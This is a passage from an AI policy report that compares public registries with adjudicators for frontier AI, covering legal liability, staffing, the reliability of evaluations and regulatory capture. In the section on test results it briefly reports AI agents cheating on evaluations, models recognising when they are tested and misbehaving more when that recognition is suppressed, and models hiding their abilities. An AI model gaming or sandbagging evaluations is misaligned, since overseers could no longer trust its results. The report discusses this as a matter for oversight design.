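People injured by a product can rarely recover money from the federal agency that approved it. They can sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but not over discretionary decisions based on public policy. The government is also immune from most claims for misrepresentation and libel. A federal registry that published Larch's false figures would therefore face little risk of liability to people who relied on them.

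Under *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), this immunity does not apply when an official breaks a specific mandatory rule, because the official has no discretion to ignore it. At two months old, Kevan Berkovitz received an oral polio vaccine that gave him polio and left him almost completely paralysed. His family claimed that one agency had licensed the vaccine without the test data its rules required, and that the FDA had released a batch that did not meet safety standards. The Supreme Court unanimously let the case go ahead.

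The government is less exposed to lawsuits when the law gives its officials more discretion. In a 1984 case about a Boeing 707 that caught fire in flight, the US Supreme Court held that the government could not be sued over aviation regulators' decision to spot-check aircraft designs instead of examining every detail. Victims might have a claim if a statute required an AI office to run six named tests and the office skipped one, but almost certainly not if the statute only required it to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The EU can owe damages for the Commission's mistakes, but when the Commission has wide discretion, a claimant has to show that it gravely and obviously exceeded the limits of that discretion.

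A failure to act is usually even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners awaiting execution asked the courts to make the FDA act against the unapproved use of lethal injection drugs. The Supreme Court ruled that judges should normally let an agency decide when not to enforce the law. Congress can change this default, as it did by letting people sue the FEC for dismissing or ignoring their complaints. Companies can also often sue when an agency misses a statutory deadline.

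Registries can also lose lawsuits for collecting too little. A federal rule had excused sponsors from posting on ClinicalTrials.gov the results of some older trials of products that the FDA approved later. The journalist Charles Seife and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, challenged the rule, and in 2020 a federal judge in New York ruled for them, finding that the 2007 act required those results. An AI registry that exempted a class of models by rule could face a similar challenge if the statute covered those models.

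### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

Private certifiers do not share the government's immunity. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. It filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel in its approved design. PIP had hired a "notified body", a private organisation authorised by a national government, to certify the implants, and EU law did not require a public authority to approve them.

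PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company, which certified PIP's quality system from 1997. TÜV's inspectors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and gave notice each time, so PIP's staff could hide the industrial silicone beforehand. During those years TÜV did not inspect PIP's business records or order tests of the implants.

Surgeons noticed that an unusual number of the implants were rupturing. In March 2010 French inspectors found the industrial silicone, and the authorities stopped sales. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. PIP went bankrupt, so women seeking compensation turned to TÜV, which still had money.

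Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that its inspectors would have discovered the fraud if they had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act if evidence suggested that a device broke the rules. The court left the question of when a certifier owes patients damages to national law. Schmitt then lost in Germany, where the courts found no sign that TÜV had received such evidence.

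French courts took longer and reached a different result. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 2015. France's highest civil court sent the case back in 2018, and in 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found TÜV negligent. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay about 20,000 women €3,000 each while the litigation continued. TÜV maintained throughout that PIP had deceived it too.

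TÜV's liability as a certifier depended on the country and on how much checking the law required. The EU has since tightened its rules, and notified bodies must now make a surprise visit at least once every five years. An AI auditor that reads only what a developer chooses to show it could easily end up in TÜV's position. A law that lists the records an auditor must inspect would protect the public better and let a careful auditor prove that it had done its job.

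American certifiers can be liable too. In *Hanberry v. Hearst* (1969), a California woman slipped in new shoes that carried Good Housekeeping magazine's seal of approval. The court let her sue the magazine's publisher for negligent misrepresentation because shoppers were meant to rely on the seal. Most American certifiers try to limit this risk through contracts, disclaimers and insurance, but an auditor's contract may not protect it against someone injured by an AI model, who will usually not have signed it.

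### Defamation, antitrust and delegation

A private body that publishes a critical finding can be sued for defamation, while the federal government is immune. The law gives critics considerable protection. *Consumer Reports* wrote that the sound of instruments from a Bose loudspeaker tended to wander "about the room". Bose sued, and in 1984 the Supreme Court ruled for the magazine because the company had not shown that the writer knew the statement was false or seriously doubted it. A well-known AI developer would probably have to meet the same standard. But the magazine spent over a decade defending one review, and a small evaluator might not be able to afford such a long defense.

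Companies can also avoid the protections defamation law gives critics by suing over how the critics got their information. X Corp. sued two nonprofits that had collected posts from its platform to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that appeals judges appeared sceptical, and one doubted that the groups could be liable for publishing true information. An AI evaluator that has signed a non-disclosure agreement is in a weaker position because it has promised the developer not to publish some of what it learns.

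A standards body risks antitrust liability when competitors help set its standards. In the 1970s, Hydrolevel sold a new safety device that shut off a boiler when its water level fell too low. An executive at the dominant manufacturer of such devices sat on the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). He helped draft an inquiry to the society, and the committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that devices like Hydrolevel's were unsafe. The manufacturer's sales staff showed the letter to customers, and Hydrolevel eventually went out of business. In *ASME v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the Supreme Court held the society liable, even though it had not approved the scheme or gained from it.

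In a related case, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow AI development when they publicly supported doing so (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Public statements in favour of a policy are weak evidence of a secret agreement, and companies are generally free to ask the government for regulation. A private standards body in which the same companies voted to delay a rival's model would be much more exposed to such a claim. Supervision by a public agency reduces this risk, as it does for FINRA, but only if Congress gives the agency real control over the body's rules.

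A private body with legal powers also needs a government agency to oversee it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), the D.C. Circuit ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine, a brokerage, until the SEC had had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put Alpine out of business before any government official had considered the case, and the Constitution probably does not allow Congress to give a private organisation that power.

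The ruling was preliminary and left FINRA's other powers in place. In 2025 the Supreme Court also allowed a private company to help run a federal telephone and internet fund, because the company worked under the Federal Communications Commission, which made the final decisions. A FINRA-style body for AI could therefore test models and recommend a ban, but a public agency should review any ban before the body enforces it. For an urgent danger, the agency would need to be able to complete that review within hours.

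### Exposure by type of body

The ratings compare the bodies' legal exposure under US law, on the assumption that a federal statute gives the private adjudicator power over developers. They describe how likely a serious claim is to succeed, not how likely somebody is to bring one.

| Ground for a lawsuit | Public registry | Public adjudicator | Private adjudicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compelled speech | Low for facts; much higher for opinions on risk | The same for any filings it requires | The same once the law makes companies file |
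| Trade secrets | Moderate if it publishes filings; low if it warned filers first | The same | Moderate, mainly for breach of contract |
| Prior restraint | Low if it cannot refuse a complete filing | High if releasing a model counts as speech | High if the law makes its approval compulsory |
| Weak reasoning or wrong procedure | Low, except for its rules and refusals | High | Moderate, mostly through the agency that supervises it |
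| Fines without a jury | Low for late filings | High for federal penalties that resemble fraud claims | Uncertain |
| Damages for a mistaken decision | Very low | Low, unless it skipped a required check | Moderate to high |
| Defamation | Very low | Very low | Low to moderate, but costly to defend |
| Antitrust | Very low | Very low | High if competitors control its decisions |
| Unlawful delegation | Very low | Low | High if its sanctions take effect without public review |

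## The expertise each kind of body needs

A registry's staff make fewer decisions than an adjudicator's, so a registry has less to defend in court and needs less expertise. A clerk can check a form for blank fields, but the registry still needs someone who knows enough about AI to choose the right fields.

### Tasks and skills at each step

| Step | Typical task | Skills |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to file | Define which models count and design the form | Knowledge of how developers train and test models; legal drafting |
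| Checking for completeness | Notice a blank or an empty answer | Careful clerical work, with help from software |
| Checking for truth | Repeat a test, or compare a claim with the developer's records | Machine learning, auditing, and subjects such as biology or computer security |
| Publication | Decide which details to withhold | Security and trade secret law |
| Judgement | Decide whether the evidence shows that a model's risks are acceptable | All the technical skills above, and experience of similar cases |
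| Sanction | Choose a remedy and defend it | Investigation and litigation |

Even the completeness check can require a trained reader, as ECHA found with chemical dossiers, and judging a developer's argument takes far more expertise. Suppose Larch, the imaginary developer, argues that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen because it answered only 31 per cent of 200 questions correctly, and that its filters would block dangerous answers anyway. An examiner has to ask whether the questions cover the steps novices find hardest and whether the filters work on requests in other languages, and has to notice what Larch left out.

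The EU's AI Office performs most of these tasks. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) lists jobs for paralegals to track deadlines and keep case files, and for operations specialists to sort incoming messages and flag inconsistencies. It also lists jobs for lawyers and for ten kinds of technology specialist to build and run tests and investigate violations. A simple registry could manage with the paralegals, the operations staff and a few specialists to keep the registration form up to date, but an adjudicator needs people in all of these roles.

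### The feasibility of four kinds of rule

Guha and colleagues assessed disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing for AI. They asked whether the necessary technical methods exist ("technical feasibility") and whether the government has the staff and organisation to apply the rules ("institutional feasibility").

They think disclosure rules depend least on officials' expertise. The company collects the information, and the law can require whatever is "relevant" or "material". Legislators also have less to agree on. They need only agree that the public should know about police use of facial recognition to require its disclosure, whereas to ban it they must agree that its harms outweigh its benefits.

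Useful disclosure is harder to achieve because officials who do not understand the models may ask the wrong questions, or ask for something developers cannot provide, such as a reliable explanation of why a model gave a particular answer. The government also needs auditors or whistleblowers to find false statements and omissions.

The US government had trouble listing its own AI systems. A 2020 executive order told federal agencies to publish inventories of how they used AI. At most half of the agencies that demonstrably used AI published one, and Customs and Border Protection refused to count its facial scanning as AI. An earlier inventory had taken about 30 Stanford students more than a year to compile. Unlike these agencies, a commercial developer has trade secrets to protect from rivals, so it would have more reason to argue over definitions.

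Guha and colleagues similarly argue that the criteria for who must register may not reflect risk. Officials would also have to process many filings, deal with evasion, and coordinate between agencies. Licensing needs standards that suit every use of a general-purpose model, and auditing needs uniform criteria and independent auditors. Guha and colleagues found "no agency well-positioned or resourced to conduct AI audits". They recommend reporting of harmful incidents and public oversight of private auditors, and warn against creating a new super-agency for AI.

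These objections apply to both registries and adjudicators. A badly designed form leaves a registry with poor information, but it may lead an adjudicator that relies on it to block a safe model or clear a dangerous one.

### Staff, budgets and pay

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best equipped of the new public bodies, but it has no power to approve or refuse a model. It tests leading models before release, with the developers' cooperation. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded supercomputers. According to its careers page, AISI adds a "technical talent allowance" to the base salary of technical staff and can hire people of almost any nationality for these jobs. In one advertisement, it offered a technical programme manager £85,000 to £135,000.

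The American equivalent is much smaller. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). IFP, a think tank, puts CAISSI's current funding at about $15 million, counting a loan from a government technology fund, and estimates that it would need at least $84 million a year to do all its work under the administration's AI plan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff as CAISSI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

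Pay is part of the centre's difficulty. IFP's estimate is based on each technical expert earning $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington, and costing about $350,000 in total. Special rules let the centre pay senior scientists more. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

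A House bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre but limit how many "critical technical experts" it could hire. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, proposed raising the sum to $100 million and removing the limit, then withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right figures, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The centre has also lost two directors. The administration dismissed one within days of hiring him in April 2026, and his successor resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

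The EU's AI Office can adjudicate, but it is short of staff. Its two enforcement units employed 71 people in August 2026 and expected about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Agence Europe reported that 40 of the whole office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The new posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget and are open only to EU citizens. They come with one-year contracts that the office can extend to six years in total, and pay follows the EU's fixed grades for contract staff. A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The office had earlier struggled to fill senior posts, including the head of its safety unit, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing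 the EU AI Office*.

New York's DIGIT is only starting to hire. Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who headed compliance at an AI security company, according to Spangler. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Assistant Director for Policy* (2026) and *Assistant Director for Operations* (2026) both offer $127,507 to $160,911. The policy post involves managing AI experts and leading the review of filings, and the operations post includes overseeing contractors and filing systems. Lawyers and managers are sensible first hires for a registry, but to check developers' risk summaries, the office will also need people who can test models.

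The FDA's drug centre has several thousand employees. In a typical year it approves around 50 entirely new drugs, along with many generics and new uses of old drugs. A team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and toxicologists reviews each new drug, usually over about ten months. A company pays more than $4 million for a full application, and Congress lets the FDA pay scientists well above the ordinary federal scale.

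An AI adjudicator would not need thousands of people, because few companies train frontier models. But the FDA has advantages besides its size that funding alone would not give an AI adjudicator. Its reviewers can discuss the design of a trial with the company before it starts, and they receive data on individual patients, so they can rerun the company's analysis. They also rely on the randomised trial, which researchers have been refining since the 1940s, while AI examiners do not yet have an equally dependable test.

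### Why test results are hard to rely on

Good tests of AI models become less useful as the models improve. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models, "saturate". Once the leading models all score close to the maximum, their scores no longer show which is better. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 86 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. By 2025 the leading models scored around 90 per cent, and some of the remaining "errors" were mistakes in the answer key.

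Developers may also train models on published questions, so Scale AI withheld the data for DualChem, a test it developed with CAISSI. DualChem covers chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and harmful uses. The best of about 30 models answered roughly 67 per cent of its 600 questions correctly, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), so the test should remain informative for a while. But it came out 20 months after Scale and the government announced their partnership, which is a long time in this industry.

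IFP explains that a model's performance also depends increasingly on "scaffolding", the software that gives it tools and lets it work through a task in steps. Testers may have to try many setups to find out what a model can do. They also have to read hundreds of pages of its reasoning to see whether it solved a problem properly, guessed, or failed because the question was flawed. Some AI agents pass by cheating, a problem common enough that CAISI has a research post about it, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*.

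Chance also affects the score. Suppose Larch's model scored 48 per cent on Larch's 200 questions, just below the 50 per cent at which Larch promised to hold the model back. If the questions are a random sample of all those Larch could have asked, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way, so the model's true score could easily be above the threshold.

Some models can also tell when somebody is testing them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models transcripts from both tests and real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human judges. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed internal signals linked to this recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model misbehaved more often in some tests,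 so a good result may partly reflect the model's awareness of the test.

These problems affect both kinds of body. A developer can report a misleadingly low score in good faith, as Larch did with Larch 4, or deliberately choose the test setup that makes its model look safest. A registry can reduce the risk of misleading scores by requiring developers to report the test setup and margin of error with each one. An adjudicator needs the same information, but it also has to reach a yes-or-no verdict from an uncertain score. That verdict can go out of date when the developer gives the model new tools, even if the model itself stays the same.

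### When an imperfect review is worth having

In an invented example, 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and a review stops 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. On average, it stops 4 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones, and misses 1 dangerous model. Only about 30 per cent of the models it stops are dangerous.

Most of the refusals are wrong because safe models far outnumber dangerous ones. If *p* is the share of models that are dangerous, *s* the share of dangerous models that the review catches, and *f* the share of safe models it wrongly stops, the share of refusals that are right is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

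The review prevents 4 dangerous releases but causes 9.5 mistaken refusals, so it is still worthwhile if a dangerous release does more than 9.5 / 4, or about 2.4, times as much harm as a mistaken refusal. The last column of the table gives this break-even ratio for other invented cases, leaving out the cost of running the review.

| Invented case, per 100 models | Dangerous models stopped | Safe models stopped | Dangerous models missed | Refusals that are right | Break-even ratio |
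|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 dangerous; catches 80%, wrongly stops 10% | 4 | 9.5 | 1 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Better tests: catches 95%, wrongly stops 2% | 4.75 | 1.9 | 0.25 | 71% | 0.4 |
| Models hide their abilities: catches 40%, wrongly stops 10% | 2 | 9.5 | 3 | 17% | 4.8 |
| Only 1 dangerous; catches 80%, wrongly stops 10% | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 7% | 12.4 |
| 20 dangerous; catches 80%, wrongly stops 10% | 16 | 8 | 4 | 67% | 0.5 |

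If a dangerous model could help someone start a pandemic, and a mistaken refusal would only delay a useful product by a few months, the true ratio is probably far above any in the table, and even a mediocre review would be worth having. If the worst likely result is embarrassing answers, a register and after-the-fact penalties make more sense.

This does not justify ever stricter reviews. Suppose the examiners in the first case become so cautious that they catch 95 per cent of dangerous models but wrongly stop 40 per cent of safe ones. They prevent 0.75 more dangerous releases and make 28.5 more mistaken refusals, so the extra caution is worthwhile only if a dangerous release is at least 38 times as harmful as a mistaken refusal. The calculation also assumes that a refusal prevents the harm, which it does not if thieves steal the model or another developer releases a similar one.

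A second review can reduce mistaken refusals. Suppose experts re-examine the 13.5 models that the first review stopped, and uphold the refusal of 90 per cent of the dangerous ones and 10 per cent of the safe ones. They then refuse 3.6 dangerous models and 0.95 safe ones, so 79 per cent of the refusals are right, though the two reviews together miss 1.4 dangerous models instead of 1. The scarce experts examine 13.5 models instead of 100. But the second review helps this much only if its errors are independent of the first's. Otherwise a flaw in the first test that made a safe model look dangerous could mislead the experts as well.

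### Learning on the job and hiring contractors

Supporters of an adjudicator can reply that the body should be created before the expertise exists, because examiners learn by judging, as the FDA's did. They are partly right, since people who have to decide real cases quickly find out which information they lack.

Examiners improve only if they learn whether their decisions were right. An examiner may hear about harm from a model she approved, but a model she refused never reaches the public, so she may never discover that it was safe. Dangerous models may also be too rare for her to learn much from them. Even a review that catches only half of dangerous models has a 19 per cent chance of catching at least four of the first five, which would look like a good record.

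AISI's experience suggests that examiners learn more from access to models than from the power to block them. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that the American centre found. AISI could not have blocked any of these models. A registry could learn in much the same way, but only if it tested models as well as storing forms.

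Another reply is that a public body can hire experts under contract. DualChem shows that this can work for building tests. The government, not Scale, chose chemistry as the subject. The federally funded research centres that the Federation of American Scientists recommends, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, could also work under contract. The federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money, and time is short when a review can last only 30 days.

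Contractors can measure a model's abilities, but officials have to decide how much risk to accept. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop that the government must analyse the results and make the decisions. To do that well, it needs employees who can spot a weak test. Its contractors may also have ties to the developers. Meta, for example, bought 49 per cent of Scale in 2025. IFP's plan for a fully funded American centre sets aside only 10 per cent of its staff and overhead costs for contracts and grants, so permanent staff would do most of the work.

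Even good experts have little effect if decision-makers do not rely on them. The American centre seems to have tested Fable days before the export controls took it offline in June, but Transformer reports that the centre's findings had little influence on the outcome. A law that creates an adjudicator could provide that whoever signs a refusal must publish, or at least record, what the examiners found and why the decision departs from it.

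## How each kind of body can be captured

A body with skilled examiners can still make bad decisions if a company or a political faction captures it. Supporters of registries argue that a registry is hard to capture because its officials decide so little.

### What counts as capture

*The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), by the economist George Stigler, is the classic account of capture. Stigler wrote that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry", which then shapes it for its own benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airline to start on the main US routes since the board's creation in 1938. On this view, a strict licensing rule can benefit the companies that already have licences.

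Stigler's theory makes capture easy to allege, since almost any rule helps somebody in the industry. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a stricter test. It defines capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove capture, an accuser has to say what the public interest required, then show that policy moved away from it in the industry's favour and that the industry intended this and worked for it.

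Many failures of oversight are not capture by this test. For example, the FDA's failure to fine sponsors for missing trial results benefits the sponsors, but an agency with more urgent work would behave the same way without pressure from them. The leniency is neglect rather than capture unless someone can show that sponsors arranged it.

AI oversight is still a likely target for capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points to the speed of innovation, the gap between what companies know and what regulators know, and the concentration of resources in a few firms. Policymakers who know they lack expertise ask for help from people who have it, most of whom work for the dominant companies.

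### Whether registries resist capture

The argument for registries rests on the premise that a company gains from influencing an official only if the official has discretion. Registry staff have less discretion than adjudicators, so companies gain less by capturing a registry. For example, a company has no reason to lobby a clerk who must accept every complete form.

Companies can also influence the legislators who write the law, so the premise about discretion is too narrow. Wei, Ezell and colleagues, in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), count legislatures, courts and White House offices, as well as agencies, among the targets of capture. An honest registry can do little if the statute exempts most of the companies it was meant to cover.

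Registry staff have little discretion over an ordinary filing, but somebody has to design and maintain the system, and its thresholds matter most. An expert told Wei and colleagues that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising the computing threshold for advanced models and widening an exemption for open-source ones. A change like that can remove a company from oversight altogether, whereas a lenient ruling by an adjudicator usually covers only one model.

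The required fields matter too. If a form requires a test score but not the number of attempts, Larch, the imaginary developer, can report 31 per cent without revealing how few attempts it made. An office that accepts every claim of confidentiality can end up with a register from which the public learns almost nothing, as happened with the EPA's files on new chemicals. It can also stop chasing late filers, and outsiders will find that inaction hard to challenge.

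Choices about a registry's rules attract less attention than a ruling on a famous model, so they are easier to influence quietly. But the rules usually apply to every company, so an official cannot easily favour just one. If the register is public, outsiders can also count the missing entries, as DeVito and colleagues did for clinical trials. A registry therefore offers fewer openings for capture than an adjudicator, and most of them come when officials write or revise its rules. Publishing each proposed change, with a list of the companies the office had met about it, would make that process easier to watch.

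### Drug companies' fees and the FDA

Drug companies pay for about two-thirds of the FDA's work on human drugs, through user fees that Congress created in 1992. A company pays the fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug, and it cannot take the application to a rival agency. Both features weaken the FDA's most obvious incentive to approve a drug.

The companies have more influence over the timetable. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including review deadlines. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with those it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later for safety reasons or to receive severe warnings. FDA staff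 disputed the data, and safety withdrawals are rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Slow reviews also harm patients. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to drugs under the fee system had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later found unsafe had cost no more than 56,000 years. If those figures are roughly right, the industry got the speed it wanted and the public also gained, so this was not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition.

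An AI regulator could therefore take money from developers without coming under their control, if the law sets the fee and nobody can withhold it after a bad result. Deadlines need more care, because developers who can bargain over whether examiners get 30 days or 90 can weaken every review without influencing any particular decision.

### Boeing staff acting for the aviation regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do part of its work. Under an arrangement that began in 2009, Boeing engineers approved parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. The practice eases the shortage of expertise, since the FAA could never employ as many aircraft engineers as Boeing does.

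Boeing's 737 MAX had software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. False readings activated the software before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people.

In September 2020, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and had called the result "catastrophic". Safety assessments assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they had told the agency. In an internal survey in 2016, 39 per cent of respondents in this role said they had felt undue pressure.

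The committee also found that FAA managers had overruled their own specialists at Boeing's urging. This is closer to capture than the user fees are, because the committee documented both pressure from the company and decisions that favoured it. The missing test result is a different kind of failure, because officials cannot be lenient about a danger they do not know about.

Boeing's engineers did not pass on the warning even though they had a formal duty to the FAA, and a developer's safety researchers usually have no such duty to the government. In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the individuals who act for it and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI law that relied on developers' own testers would need to protect them in a similar way from the start.

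### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. US financial rules favoured highly rated securities, so a top rating worked partly like a licence to sell a security widely. Investors originally paid for the ratings, but in the 1970s the agencies began charging the issuers instead. An issuer that disliked one agency's rating could then take its business to another.

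In 2006 the agency Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011), which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of them. House prices had collapsed and the agencies' models were poor, so the downgrades do not prove that payment was to blame.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) provides better evidence, from the period when the agencies switched from charging investors to charging issuers. Standard & Poor's switched in 1974, a few years after Moody's. While Standard & Poor's still charged investors, it rated bonds lower than Moody's rated the same bonds. After it switched, the gap disappeared. Its ratings rose only for bonds that promised larger fees or had lower credit quality, where it had the most to gain from being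 generous.

The Council on Foreign Relations analysis of an AI regulator, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, calls this payment model the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators. A developer may have even more leverage than a bond issuer, because it also controls how much of the AI model the evaluator can see.

In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to issuers. The final law instead required the SEC to study the idea, and the SEC never adopted it, but pollution regulators in India tested a similar system.

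### The Gujarat audit experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor each year to measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution control board. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board on a two-year trial of a different system. They took 473 factories, randomly selected 233 for the new system and left the rest under the old one. The new system made four changes:

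- Factories received an auditor by random assignment.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine solid particles in smoke). Independent measurements put the true share at 59 per cent. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report a factory as within the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

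Factories under the new system also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, and the worst polluters cut the most.

A calculation shows why the old system produced so many false reports. Suppose an honest bad report raises an auditor's chance of losing a client by *r*, the client is worth *V*, the chance that a false report is detected is *q*, and the penalty is *P*. A false report is profitable when *rV* exceeds *qP*. If an AI developer is worth $1 million to an evaluator, *r* is 60 per cent and *q* is 5 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $12 million to deter a false report. Random assignment and central payment reduce *r* towards zero, and repeated measurements raise *q*.

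The experiment tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve by itself. A government that assigned AI evaluators but never checked their work would adopt only part of what succeeded in Gujarat. To copy the rest, it would have to pay the evaluators itself with money collected from developers and have another team repeat a sample of the tests.

AI evaluation would be harder to police. The Gujarat technicians were measuring smoke against a numerical limit, whereas two competent teams can disagree in good faith about what a model can do. There are also far fewer qualified evaluators than pollution auditors. If only three organisations can test for biological risks, they will deal with the same developers repeatedly, and their staff may hope to work for those developers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy want conflict-of-interest rules that make evaluation a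 profession "rather than a waystation to frontier company employment". Without such rules, a developer could later reward a friendly evaluator, even if it had not chosen or paid that evaluator for the test.

The factories also knew that the pollution board could penalise or close them. Honest reports about AI models would probably have less effect if they went to an office with no power to act.

### How AI companies influence policy

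Wei and colleagues interviewed AI policy experts in 17 sessions in January and February 2024. They did not approach anyone working for a company that develops general-purpose models. Most experts did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the industry had.

Stigler's theory would predict that large developers want strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Only three interviews covered using AI policy to affect competition, and one expert said that regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. Most of the experts instead feared weak regulation or none at all.

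| Channel of influence | Interviews that named it as important |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting, such as framing regulation as a threat to the race with China | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying, private meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence on academics, often through research funding or computing power | 10 |
| Information management, such as withholding facts about training data | 9 |
| Status, meaning officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
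| Influence on the media | 7 |

Several of these channels would work on a registry as well as on an adjudicator. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to argue "in the technical weeds", where they have more data than the officials. A registry would face that kind of argument when deciding which test results to put on a form.

The interviews show what informed outsiders believed, but they did not measure whether lobbying changed any law. A larger study, *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture* (2026) by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, has a similar limit. It analysed news coverage of major AI events and found signs of 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*. These signs are evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but Carpenter and Moss's test also requires evidence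 that policy changed as a result.

New York's RAISE Act comes closer to meeting it. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned unreasonably dangerous releases and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta, IBM and several universities, paid for advertisements against the bill. Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million from backers such as the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, as its first target in a congressional race. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated the final text, which dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

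The industry clearly wanted a weaker law, and it got one. It is less certain that lobbying caused this, because Hochul also had a respectable reason for the change, since matching California would spare companies two sets of rules. People who think the available tests are too poor to support a ban would also deny that the change harmed the public. But if lobbying did cause the change, companies turned a law with a safety standard into one that mainly requires disclosure. A registry may look free of capture because companies got what they wanted before it opened.

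### The dispute over a FINRA-style body

None of the experts in early 2024 thought AI companies were trying to capture the structure of a future regulator. By the summer of 2026, that structure was the main subject of dispute. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) had proposed a body modelled on FINRA, and Google had made a similar proposal two months later.

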